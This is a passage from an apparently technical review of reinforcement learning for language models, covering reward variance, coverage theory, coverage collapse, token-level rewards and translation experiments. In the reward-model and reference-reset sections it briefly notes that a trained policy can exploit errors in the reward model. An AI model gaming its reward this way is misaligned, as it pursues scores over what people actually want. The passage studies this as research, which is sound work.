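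With the group baseline, only groups containing both correct and wrong answers produce an update, but this is not true of every baseline. Nie and colleagues gave each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1, regardless of the rest of the group. After 200 steps with groups of four, this version reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for the group baseline. With groups of eight, the figures were 85.8% and 81.7%, so the much larger gap at four is probably specific to that set-up.

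A group of sampled responses that are all wrong can still help, because lowering the probability of those wrong answers leaves more for all other answers, including correct ones. The help is small when correct answers are very unlikely. If a response is correct with probability $p$, lowering the probability of an average wrong answer has $p/(1-p)$ times the useful effect of reinforcing an average correct one, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all responses. This ratio is a third at $p=0.25$ and about a millionth at $p=10^{-6}$, while the noise from each response does not shrink in the same way. A fixed baseline therefore suits a model that already solves a fair share of its problems, but would do little for one that almost never succeeds.

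### Vanishing gradients when rewards barely vary

Exact ties are unusual with a reward model, but its scores can be so close together that the effect is similar. Razin and colleagues proved a limit on how much a model can learn from such scores. For rewards between −1 and 1 and responses of $L$ tokens,

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\rVert\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\;\operatorname{SD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]^{2/3}.$$

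Here $V$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, SD is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own responses, and $\gamma$ is the maximum sensitivity of the logits to small changes in the parameters. If the standard deviation falls a thousandfold, the upper limit on the gradient falls a hundredfold.

The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so a model that writes uniformly poor responses can have as small a gradient as one that writes uniformly excellent ones. Drawing more samples doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem concerns the exact gradient, averaged over every possible response. An excellent response with a probability of one in a billion adds almost nothing to that average. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this difficulty, but Razin and colleagues show that PPO does not.

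They looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the pre-trained models GPT-2 and T5-base. The rewards were task metrics or learned scorers, none of them trained on human preferences. In three datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. This was most common where the task least resembled pre-training text, such as describing a table in one sentence. The models often continued the input instead of doing the task, and all their likely continuations scored about equally badly. PPO improved the reward on these prompts less than on others. On the two worst-affected datasets they analysed this way, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the size of its change in reward was 0.46 and 0.48 under PPO, but only 0.16 and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

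Those correlations could also arise because PPO never sampled a good response. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built small classification tasks in which they could compute the gradient over every possible answer. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning made very slow progress on these examples, while supervised training soon reached the maximum reward. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/SD², compared with at most ln(1/SD) for supervised training. At a standard deviation (SD) of 0.001, these are a million and about 7, leaving out constant factors.

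Raising the learning rate, flattening the output distribution and adding an entropy bonus all failed to improve the reward on the affected datasets. A short round of supervised fine-tuning worked much better. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled inputs for 40% of the usual steps let the later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full supervised fine-tuning.

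This is a problem for any explanation based on pre-training alone. GPT-2 and T5 were already pre-trained, yet on some tasks PPO had almost no learning signal until training on a few demonstrations changed which responses were likely. Both models are much smaller than current ones, and larger base models may attempt unfamiliar tasks often enough to avoid the problem on many prompts. Razin and colleagues leave that question to future work.

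### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

The spread of scores depends on the reward model as well as the language model. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model could rank every response correctly and still score the best only a thousandth of a point above the worst.

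They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where Var is the average reward variance at the start of training. They then consider a simplified policy with a separate adjustable logit for each response. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost wholly inaccurate one that makes it much faster. The faster one scores a single good response far above all the others, and the order of the others hardly matters for early progress.

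Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B after supervised fine-tuning. In place of human judgments, they used the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. The five trained models correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses, and their variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63.

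Training on the squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.256. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. An average of variance and a broader accuracy measure had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from seven reward functions, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so they illustrate the theorem more than they estimate its strength in ordinary RLHF.

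The reward model's accuracy still affects the final result of training. With a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could later fall, as the policy exploited the reward model's errors. In tests with publicly available reward models, the one with the largest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but no matching rise in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models, since a reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

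If the scores within a group were all squeezed together by the same factor, GRPO's division by their standard deviation would undo this. The division would also magnify any errors in the scores by that factor, so it is only a partial solution.

### How too much concentration removes the signal

A model that always wrote the same response would have a reward variance of zero under every reward model. Reinforcement learning needs some likely responses to score higher than others, so a model's responses can be too concentrated. Karouzos and colleagues found fewer than two distinct meanings in sixteen answers from the finished models they measured, so such models may not be far from this limit.

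Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, looked for this limit in code generation, with unit tests as the reward. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on example solutions, using from 1 to 5.8 passes through the data, then gave each version the same GRPO training with groups of eight. More fine-tuning lowered the entropy of the first token from 0.227 to 0.120 nats and raised the chance that a single answer was correct from 15.1% to 18.7%. After GRPO the order reversed, with peak pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten answers is correct) at 81% for the version with the least fine-tuning and 48% for the version with the most.

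The explanation uses the mixed-group formula. In groups of eight, most groups are unanimous once $p$ falls below 0.083. Early in training, the most fine-tuned Qwen model fell to about 2%, where only 15% of groups would be mixed. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started at 35% or more, stayed well above the threshold and showed no reversal.

The formula accounts for the Qwen model's difficulty in recovering better than for its initial fall. Before GRPO, the most fine-tuned version was at more than twice the threshold and had the highest pass@10 of the five, so its groups did not obviously lack variety. A group with no gradient also cannot itself lower accuracy. The size of the reversal depends on the evaluation too. With 128 samples per problem instead of 20, pass@10 after training was 60% for the least fine-tuned version and 55% for the most. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that a more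 accurate starting model can be worse for reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that low entropy was the cause.

### What token-level rewards add

If late feedback were a serious obstacle, giving a reward at every token should improve training a great deal. Chan and colleagues tried this without collecting new feedback. A reward model is usually a transformer, a network whose attention weights determine how much each token contributes to later calculations. Chan and colleagues' method divides the final score among the tokens in proportion to those weights. The shares add up to the original score, so each complete response earns the same total and the best possible policy is unchanged. They also tried dividing the score evenly.

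The experiments used PPO to train GPT-2 on film reviews, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on summaries, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on dialogue. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews, and reward models trained on preference data scored the other two tasks. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | Score on the last token | Divided evenly | Divided by attention |
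|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, dividing the reward by attention reached ordinary RLHF's best reward in fewer than half the steps. On summaries it made little difference. In dialogue, an automated judge preferred the resulting responses 69% of the time, but dividing the reward evenly achieved about 86% of the gain in reward. Because an even division contains no information about which tokens were good, its success suggests that much of the difficulty lay in PPO's value estimate, which is easier to learn when rewards arrive steadily. In another test that supports this explanation, Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to be longer, and ordinary RLHF became unstable while every version with divided rewards stayed stable. However, they did not search extensively for better PPO settings,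 which might have prevented some of those failures.

Zhong and colleagues report larger gains from Reinforced Token Optimization. They first train a model on preference pairs with DPO, then reward each token according to how much more likely that model makes it than the reference model does. PPO with these rewards beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, and matched it with an eighth of the data. The method changes both what the reward measures and when it arrives, so the 7.5-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of delaying the reward until the end of the text.

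Comparisons that hold the algorithm fixed show smaller gains, though they come from narrower tasks with automatic rewards. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) reports that token-level rewards under GRPO raised the share of searches with the right document in first place from 39.1% to 39.6% on one dataset and from 48.8% to 50.0% on another. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), directing each reward to the tokens responsible for it added 1.3 to 1.6 points on database queries with three rewards per response, and 2.4 to 3.2 points on instruction-following tasks with five to thirteen. The larger gain with more rewards makes sense, because adding more scores into a single sum hides more about which tokens were responsible for each score.

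These results suggest that scoring a text only at the end makes learning slower and less stable but doesn't prevent it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that most methods for training language models still learn from the complete final outcome. Rare success is harder to fix, because dividing a score among tokens leaves nothing to learn from if every response scores zero. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) reports its largest gains on competition-level problems, where final answers give little signal, but its token rewards come from a separate model that judges the reasoning steps and so adds information about partial progress. Without such information, the starting model has to produce some successes by itself.

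## Mathematical analysis: how often the base model must already produce good answers

### Response coverage and best-of-N sampling

Reinforcement learning can build on a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, but hardly on one that solves it once in a trillion. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, express this difference as one number for a whole set of prompts. For a prompt $x$, let $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ be the set of optimal responses, meaning those with the highest possible reward. The response coverage of a policy $\pi$ is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of an optimal response:

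$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\mid x)}\right].$$

The fraction is the average number of responses the model must write to produce an optimal one. A smaller number means better coverage, and the best possible value is 1. Theorists usually use "base model" to mean the model that reinforcement learning starts from, even if it has already had supervised fine-tuning, as in InstructGPT.

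Suppose a model faces two equally common prompts and gives an optimal response 50% of the time on one and 1% of the time on the other. Its coverage is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. A model that succeeded 25% of the time on both prompts would have a coverage of 4, even though its average success rate would be slightly lower. If the first model's success rate on the harder prompt fell to one in a million, its average success rate would drop only from 25.5% to about 25%, but its coverage would worsen from 51 to about 500,000. Coverage therefore depends mostly on the hardest prompts, and it is infinite if there is even one prompt on which the model never succeeds.

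Best-of-N sampling shows what the number means in practice. This method does no training. It draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward, so it misses an optimal response only when none of the $N$ is optimal. If each is optimal with probability $p$, the chance of that is

$$(1-p)^N\le\frac{1}{(1+p)^N}\le\frac{1}{1+Np}<\frac{1}{Np}.$$

The failure rate averaged over prompts is at most $\mathcal{C}_\pi/N$, so $\mathcal{C}_\pi/\varepsilon$ samples are enough for a failure rate of $\varepsilon$. For the two-prompt model and a 10% failure rate, this bound gives 510 samples, while the exact calculation gives 161. When all prompts are equally hard, the required number of samples is close to $\mathcal{C}_\pi\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so it grows roughly in proportion to the coverage number.

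The definition suits right-or-wrong rewards better than human preferences. Reward models rarely give two responses the same score, so the optimal set may contain a single text, and a model could consistently write excellent answers but almost never produce that one. For RLHF, it is better to count every response above some fixed standard. The standard can't be relative to the model's own output, because any model, whatever its quality, needs a hundred samples on average to produce one from its own top 1%.

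### How next-token training produces coverage

Nothing in the definition explains why a model trained to predict text should have good coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give an explanation based on how the model's probabilities compare with those of its training data. They define a coverage profile, which depends on the number of samples $N$ that someone is willing to draw:

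$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\mathbb{P}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the distribution of the data and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. The profile is the share of the data's responses that are at least $N$ times rarer under the model than in the data, so smaller is again better. To connect the profile with a task, Chen and colleagues assume that the data contains good responses reasonably often. Suppose that 10% of the data's responses to a prompt are correct, and that only 1% of all the data's responses are at least 100 times rarer under the model. Best-of-N with about 1,000 samples then fails at most roughly 10% of the time.

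The pre-training loss, cross-entropy, equals the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence from the data to the model. That divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi_D/\hat\pi)$, whereas the coverage profile measures how often the ratio $\pi_D/\hat\pi$ is at least $N$, so the loss can rank models wrongly for coverage. For example, if model A makes every good response 20 times rarer than the data does, its divergence is 3 nats. If model B matches the data on 99% of responses but makes the other 1% essentially impossible, with a log-ratio of 1,000 nats each, its divergence is about 10 nats. Model B has the worse loss, but at $N=10$ its coverage profile is only 1%, while model A's is 100%. At $N=100$, model B's is still 1%, but model A's falls to 0%.

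A low divergence guarantees some coverage, since $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le \mathrm{KL}/\ln(N/e)$. But divergence adds up over tokens. An error of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the inequality then guarantees a coverage profile of at most 10% only at about 10<sup>44</sup> samples. Divergence can also be infinite when coverage is fine. Suppose one response appears once in 1,000 examples and the model trains on 500. The training set has a 61% chance of missing that response, in which case the simplest statistical model gives it a probability of zero. The divergence is then infinite, even though the model leaves only 0.1% of the data uncovered.

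Chen and colleagues prove that this is typical of training by maximum likelihood. Leaving out constants and the small probability that the guarantee fails, a model trained on $n$ examples has

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\;\lesssim\;\frac{d_{\text{fine}}}{n\ln N}+\frac{d_{\text{coarse}}}{n},$$

where the two $d$ terms measure how many distinguishable models the training could have chosen among, at a fine and a coarse resolution. Response length does not appear explicitly.

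The proof relies on the logarithm in the loss. If a model gives a training text at most $1/N$ of its true probability, its loss on that text rises by at least $\ln N$ nats. If it does this on 5% of the texts, they add at least $0.05\ln N$ nats to its average loss per text. To remain the best fit, the model would have to offset this by giving other texts more than their true probability, but any model can gain only a limited amount that way. The best-fitting model therefore cannot severely underweight many of the texts. The argument holds even if a few texts have enormous losses, which would greatly increase the average divergence.

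The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly and that training finds the best fit. For plain stochastic gradient descent with one pass over the data, Chen and colleagues show that coverage can depend on length after all, and that limiting the size of each gradient removes this dependence. They suspect that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, helps in a similar way. Their experiments on a small graph-reasoning task also show that coverage can worsen late in training while divergence keeps improving, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss is not always the best one to sample from.

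Their set-up divides text into prompts and responses and uses the same prompts before and after, so it resembles supervised fine-tuning more than pre-training on web pages, where good answers to a given request may be rare. A model with good coverage of the web could still answer the frog-story prompt with a list of assignments, as GPT-3 did.

### Coverage limits computation more than feedback

Best-of-N tries responses blindly, and an algorithm that chose its experiments carefully might need fewer. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, find that careful choice can save feedback but not computation. They count the responses that a person or program scores separately from the responses that the model generates. The goal is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, $\pi^\star_\beta$, and their version of coverage is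 a worst case instead of an average:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Because the optimum reweights the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, this ratio can't exceed $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the reward. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is about 22,000.

An earlier algorithm, XPO, rewards the model for trying informative responses. The number of scores it needs depends on $d$, the number of features that describe a response, not on coverage. However, nobody had shown how to carry out its optimisation step efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that when $d$ is large, any algorithm in their framework must generate a number of responses of order $\min(C_{\text{cov}},e^{1/(2\beta)})$, unless it collects scores for at least an eighth of all possible responses.

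In the construction behind this bound, only one hidden response earns a high reward, and the base model rarely produces it. Other models in the class also rarely produce it unless their parameters point in almost exactly the right direction, and finding that direction by trial and error takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$. The only other option is to sample the base model until it produces the response.

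Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many pairs of responses but obtains scores for a pair only when its two responses differ in a way that earlier scored pairs do not cover. The number of such pairs stays bounded however many responses the model generates. The algorithm then fits a reward estimate to the scores and uses it to filter further samples from the base model, except where the estimate is based on too little data. The number of scores does not grow with $C_{\text{cov}}$, but the amount of computation does.

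This matters for RLHF because human judgements cost far more to collect than samples do to generate, and Foster and colleagues note that their main algorithms extend to comparisons between responses. In the standard pipeline, though, a reward model trained on human judgements can score each response with little computation, so poor coverage mostly adds computation. It adds human work when developers need new comparisons of responses that were not in the reward model's training data.

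Searching token by token can reduce the computation further if the optimal policy also has a simple token-by-token form. Suppose the optimal policy doubles the base model's probability for each of ten tokens. The ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the base model's is then 1,024 for the whole response but only 2 at each token.

### The base model barrier

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study prompts that the base model almost never answers correctly. Each prompt has exactly one correct response of $L$ tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of $k$, and the verifiable reward is zero for any other text. The model computes its logits from fixed features, so training adjusts only the weights on those features. They also assume a margin $\gamma$, which means some weight vector of length 1 scores every correct next token at least $\gamma$ above the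 alternatives, as long as the text so far is correct.

Where the base model already has some success, the news is good. If the policy that generates responses gives the correct one a probability of at least $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient can raise it to $1-\varepsilon$ on average with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu say that a prompt is on the base model's support when $\alpha$ shrinks no faster than a polynomial in $L$. Off the support, the base model does little better than random guessing, which succeeds with probability $k^{-L}$.

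They define the likelihood quantile to describe a whole set of prompts. If 1,000 prompts are sorted by the probability that the base model answers them correctly, the quantile at 5% is the probability for the 50th from the bottom. The number of queries needed to reduce the error rate to $\varepsilon$ is proportional to one divided by the quantile at $\varepsilon$, up to a ceiling of order $k^L$. If the base model has almost no chance of answering 5% of prompts correctly and at least a 10% chance on all the others, reaching an error rate of 6% takes few queries, but reaching 4% could take a number of order $k^L$, which is about 10<sup>193</sup> for a vocabulary of $k = 32$ and a length of $L = 128$ tokens.

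Provably, no algorithm with access to the same base model and rewards can do much better in the worst case. Better pre-training does not remove this limit. With too few labelled examples to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, for any pre-training method for these models there is a task on which its quantile at $\varepsilon$ is no better than random guessing. With enough examples, the pre-trained model already has an error rate near $\varepsilon$, so reinforcement learning can add little.

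This statement concerns the hardest tasks, on which the base model is either nearly certain of the answer or has no idea. For real models, many prompts fall between these extremes. Ellison and colleagues found both right and wrong answers in roughly half of their groups of eight, and the positive result applies to such prompts, at least loosely.

Rewards for intermediate steps remove the exponential growth in the number of queries. If the learner can check after every token whether the text so far is correct, the number grows with $Lk$ instead of $k^L$. For 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32, $Lk$ is 4,096. The base model then needs only a reasonable chance of writing each correct token once the previous ones are right.

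In a small experiment, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu drew prompts from 32 clusters, and for four of these the base model's chance of a correct answer was below 10<sup>−12</sup>. After 4,000 policy-gradient steps with outcome rewards, the average chance for those four was still about zero, whereas rewards at every token raised it.

The intermediate reward in the theorem, however, shows whether each token matches the only correct answer, so a learner could find the whole answer by trying at most $k$ tokens at each position. Developers have no such check for an essay or a conversation, and a learned model that judges partial answers makes mistakes.

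Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also looked for the barrier in Qwen3-8B by comparing it with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. Both versions had an estimated quantile of zero for the hardest problems. They took 64 samples per problem, and a model with a 1% chance of success on each sample would fail all 64 about half the time. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't show that a model had no chance of solving a problem.

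### How training can destroy good coverage

Coverage at the start does not guarantee coverage later, because reinforcement learning samples from a model that keeps changing. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can begin with a coverage of 6 and still make the optimal response extremely unlikely, even while the average reward rises. This coverage collapse, as they call it, happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. Each response also has its own logit, so learning about one response can't accidentally change the logit of another.

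Their example has one prompt and depends on the accuracy $\varepsilon$ that training should reach. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, it looks like this:

| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 0.9997 | 1/3 |
| 10,000 useless responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

REINFORCE changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average starts at 0.5, so the logits of both good responses rise. The rise is proportional to 1/6 × 0.5, or 0.083, for the best response and 0.167 for the runner-up. The runner-up's logit rises twice as fast because the policy produces that response twice as often, even though its reward is slightly lower.

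The gap then keeps widening, because a more probable runner-up gets larger updates. Each useless response is too rare for its logit to fall much, so most of the improvement in reward comes from raising the logits of the good responses, mainly the runner-up's. Probabilities add up to one, so the runner-up eventually takes probability from the best response as well as from the useless ones. Once the runner-up has nearly all the probability, the average reward is about 0.9997. The best response's reward is then only 0.0003 above average, and the response almost never appears, so its gradient nearly vanishes. Razin and colleagues studied prompts on which the reward hardly varies at the start, whereas here training removes the variation.

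By the theorem, the optimal response's probability at the low point is less than one in 10 billion for this value of $\varepsilon$. With the largest learning rate the theorem allows, REINFORCE then needs more than 50 billion steps to come within 0.0001 of the maximum reward and stay there. Best-of-N would find the optimal response after six samples on average.

A KL penalty towards the base model does not solve the problem. To allow a policy within 0.0001 of the maximum, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ can be at most about 0.0002, and a penalty that weak stops the collapse only after most of the damage is done. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the policy could not get that close to the maximum, because the optimal policy under that penalty would still make the second-best response almost twice as likely as the best one.

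The example is less alarming than its step count suggests, because a policy stuck on the runner-up loses only 0.0003 of the reward, which no user would notice. The lower bound on the number of steps also falls quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows, to several hundred at 0.001 and almost none at 0.01. The theorem shows that starting from good coverage does not guarantee that REINFORCE will be efficient.

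Huang and colleagues also simulated a larger gap between the top two rewards, with a runner-up reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/16 for the best response. REINFORCE's reward plateaued for a long time but reached 0.99 after 7,364 steps.

### Resetting the reference model

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to penalise distance from a recent version of the policy instead of from the original base model. Training proceeds in rounds. Each round applies a strong KL penalty towards the current policy, improves the policy until it is close to the penalised optimum, and then makes the result the new reference. If every round reached its optimum exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

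$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each round multiplies a response's weight by a factor that depends on its reward, not on how common it already is. With $\beta=1$, the best response and the runner-up are multiplied by almost the same factor, about 2.72. In one round, the best response rises from 16.7% to 24.4% and the runner-up from 33.3% to 48.7%. The runner-up's relative lead shrinks slightly each round and disappears after about 2,300 rounds. The best response never becomes rarer than it was at the start.

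After $t$ exact rounds, the reward is within $\beta\ln(\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}})/t$ of the maximum. For a coverage of 6 and $\beta=1$, this gap falls below 0.01 within 180 rounds. Real training only approximates each round's optimum, and small errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round comes close enough to its optimum, the policy produces optimal responses to most prompts at least half as often as the base model did, throughout training.

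For a simplified PPO with fixed features, the total number of gradient steps grows in proportion to $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the scale of the features and rewards. This result gives only a growth rate, and at $\varepsilon=0.0001$, $1/\varepsilon^3$ is a trillion, more than the 50 billion steps in the bound for REINFORCE. PPO's proven advantage over REINFORCE therefore appears only at even smaller $\varepsilon$. In the simulation, the advantage appeared much sooner. Training reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps, and after 520 steps when it was reset every 10.

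Several developers already reset or update the reference model, including DeepSeek for its R1 reasoning model and Moonshot for its Kimi models. Huang and colleagues note that common practice still differs from their theory, because many projects take only one to four gradient steps per round or use no KL penalty.

In RLHF, repeated resets can let the policy exploit errors in the reward model, a risk that doesn't arise with a reliable automatic check. Developers often keep a fixed reference to prevent this, and resets gradually remove that protection. After $t$ exact rounds, the policy is the one that would be optimal under a fixed reference with a penalty $t$ times weaker. Reaching that policy through resets is safer for coverage, but it is still just as far from the base model.

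### Separate responses and shared parameters

All four analyses simplify how a network learns. The collapse theorem assumes that every response has its own logit, and most of the other results assume that training only adjusts weights on fixed features. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning large models works roughly like this, but a long reinforcement learning run may also change the features.

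The simplification matters most for rare good answers. In the hidden-response construction, nothing the model commonly writes resembles the answer it needs, which is rarely true of language. A model that learns to check its arithmetic on easy problems may start to solve hard ones it had never solved before, so its coverage of the hard problems can improve before it has succeeded on any of them. This transfer can also do harm, since reinforcing a confident tone in correct answers may make wrong answers more confident too.

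The lower bounds show that an algorithm cannot rely on this kind of transfer for every task. They do not rule it out, and we can't use them to predict how often a real network will benefit from it. The limits of best-of-N depend much less on these assumptions, because they follow from the probability of an acceptable answer alone.

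## Training experiments on translation and chat models: when simple reinforcement learning works

### Moving gradually from imitation to reward

Researchers trained text generators on scores for complete outputs well before RLHF, often in machine translation. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) describe the search problem in terms close to the later explanation of RLHF. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, there are between 10<sup>40</sup> and 10<sup>120</sup> possible outputs, and a model with random parameters has almost no chance of writing a good one. They tried REINFORCE from a random start, but it never converged in a reasonable time.

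Next-word training removes most of the difficulty of searching the output space. By one estimate, an untrained model has a perplexity of about 10,000, so it is effectively choosing among the whole vocabulary, while a good trained model has a perplexity of about 50. For a ten-word sentence, this reduces the effective number of outputs from 10<sup>40</sup> to about 10<sup>17</sup>.

Ranzato and colleagues made the search easier with a method called MIXER, which first trains the model purely by imitation. In the next stage, the model writes the last two or three words of each sequence itself. REINFORCE trains it on those words using a score for the whole sequence, while imitation continues on the rest. Each later stage adds two or three more words to the part that REINFORCE trains, until it covers the full sequence. At a perplexity of 50, a two-word ending has only about 2,500 effective possibilities,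 so the model samples good endings fairly often.

The scores measured similarity to a human-written reference, not human preferences. The reward for translations and image captions was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the reference. The reward for news headlines was ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's word pairs that also appear in the output. The table compares MIXER with plain imitation and with Data as Demonstrator, an imitation method that sometimes gives the model its own previous word as input instead of the reference word.

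| Task | Imitation | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, Data as Demonstrator achieved about 80% of MIXER's gain without using a reward. Much of that gain may therefore come from practice at continuing the model's own text, including its mistakes. In headline writing, the reward clearly made a difference. Training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80, while training on BLEU raised it to 9.32. An effect unrelated to the reward would be unlikely to move BLEU in opposite directions.

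MIXER's success shows that imitation can provide a workable starting point, but Ranzato and colleagues also found the mixed objective and the gradual schedule important in all three tasks. Some earlier applications of REINFORCE had succeeded by switching directly from imitation to reward. The recurrent networks trained with MIXER were tiny by current standards, with 128 to 512 hidden units.

### How far a better word can climb

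Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that pre-training also causes a problem by concentrating the model's probability on a few words. The model keeps sampling those words, so if a better word ranks lower, training may hardly ever try it.

They tested this by simulating a single word choice among 30,715 possible tokens. Each token had its own adjustable logit, with starting values taken from a real pre-trained translation model. The correct token earned a reward of 2, any other token among the ten most likely at the start earned 1, and the rest earned 0.

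In the simulation, the right token became the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability barely changed even after a million steps, roughly the number Choshen and colleagues estimate for a real translation run. In their translation model, the reference word was already the first choice in about two-thirds of contexts. In about half of the others it ranked fourth or lower, so in roughly one context in six the right word started at a rank where the simulation showed little or no progress.

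A common token's logit can rise faster than that of a rarer token with a higher reward, as in the coverage collapse described by Huang and colleagues. Suppose the right token has a reward of 2, the other top-ten tokens 1, and all remaining tokens 0. If the top ten together hold 90% of the probability, with 60% on the most likely token and 2% on the right one, the average reward is 0.92. Each token's logit changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.60 × 0.08, or 0.048, for the most likely token and 0.02 × 1.08, or about 0.022, for the right one. The most likely token's logit rises faster, despite its reward being half as large, because the model samples that token thirty times as often.

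Some features of the simulation made learning easier than in practice. The reward had no noise, and the learning rate of 0.1 was about a thousand times the usual one for translation models. Smaller rates produced no improvement. But other features made learning harder. Learning about one context could not help in any other, and this kind of transfer is the main way a network might do better. The simulation also allowed only one right answer, whereas a translator can often choose among several good words.

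### Rewarding every translation equally

Choshen and colleagues also asked whether training can appear successful without an informative reward. In another simulation, they gave every token a reward of 1. The logits then don't change on average, but each update still raises the probability of the sampled token. That token was usually likely already, so most updates make the distribution more concentrated. A single update to each of 10,000 starting distributions lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, where peakiness is the share of probability held by the few most likely tokens.

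They then trained a real German–English translation model with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73, and the average entropy of its next-token distributions fell from 3.45 to 2.82. More reference words ranked first in the model's predictions and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change in the other top ten ranks. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, the score still rose to 30.72. They concluded that at least part of the benefit researchers had credited to reinforcement learning may come from sharper distributions and not from the reward.

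This result would be troubling for RLHF, because a model that improves equally under any reward is not learning what people want. (Some recent language models have also improved under random rewards.) But the constant reward reproduced a gain of only 0.42 BLEU points, and two small gains of the same size can have different causes. Peakiness is also an incomplete explanation. Sharpening a distribution without reordering it doesn't change which token is most likely, so it can't affect a translation that always takes the top token. It could help with sampling or with beam search, which keeps several partial translations and compares their total probabilities.

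Learning stopped when Choshen and colleagues subtracted a baseline that made the expected reward zero. A baseline speeds up learning in theory, and it did in their own simulations. They took its failure here as another sign that the original gain had come from always reinforcing whatever the model sampled.

### Rewards matter more in a new domain

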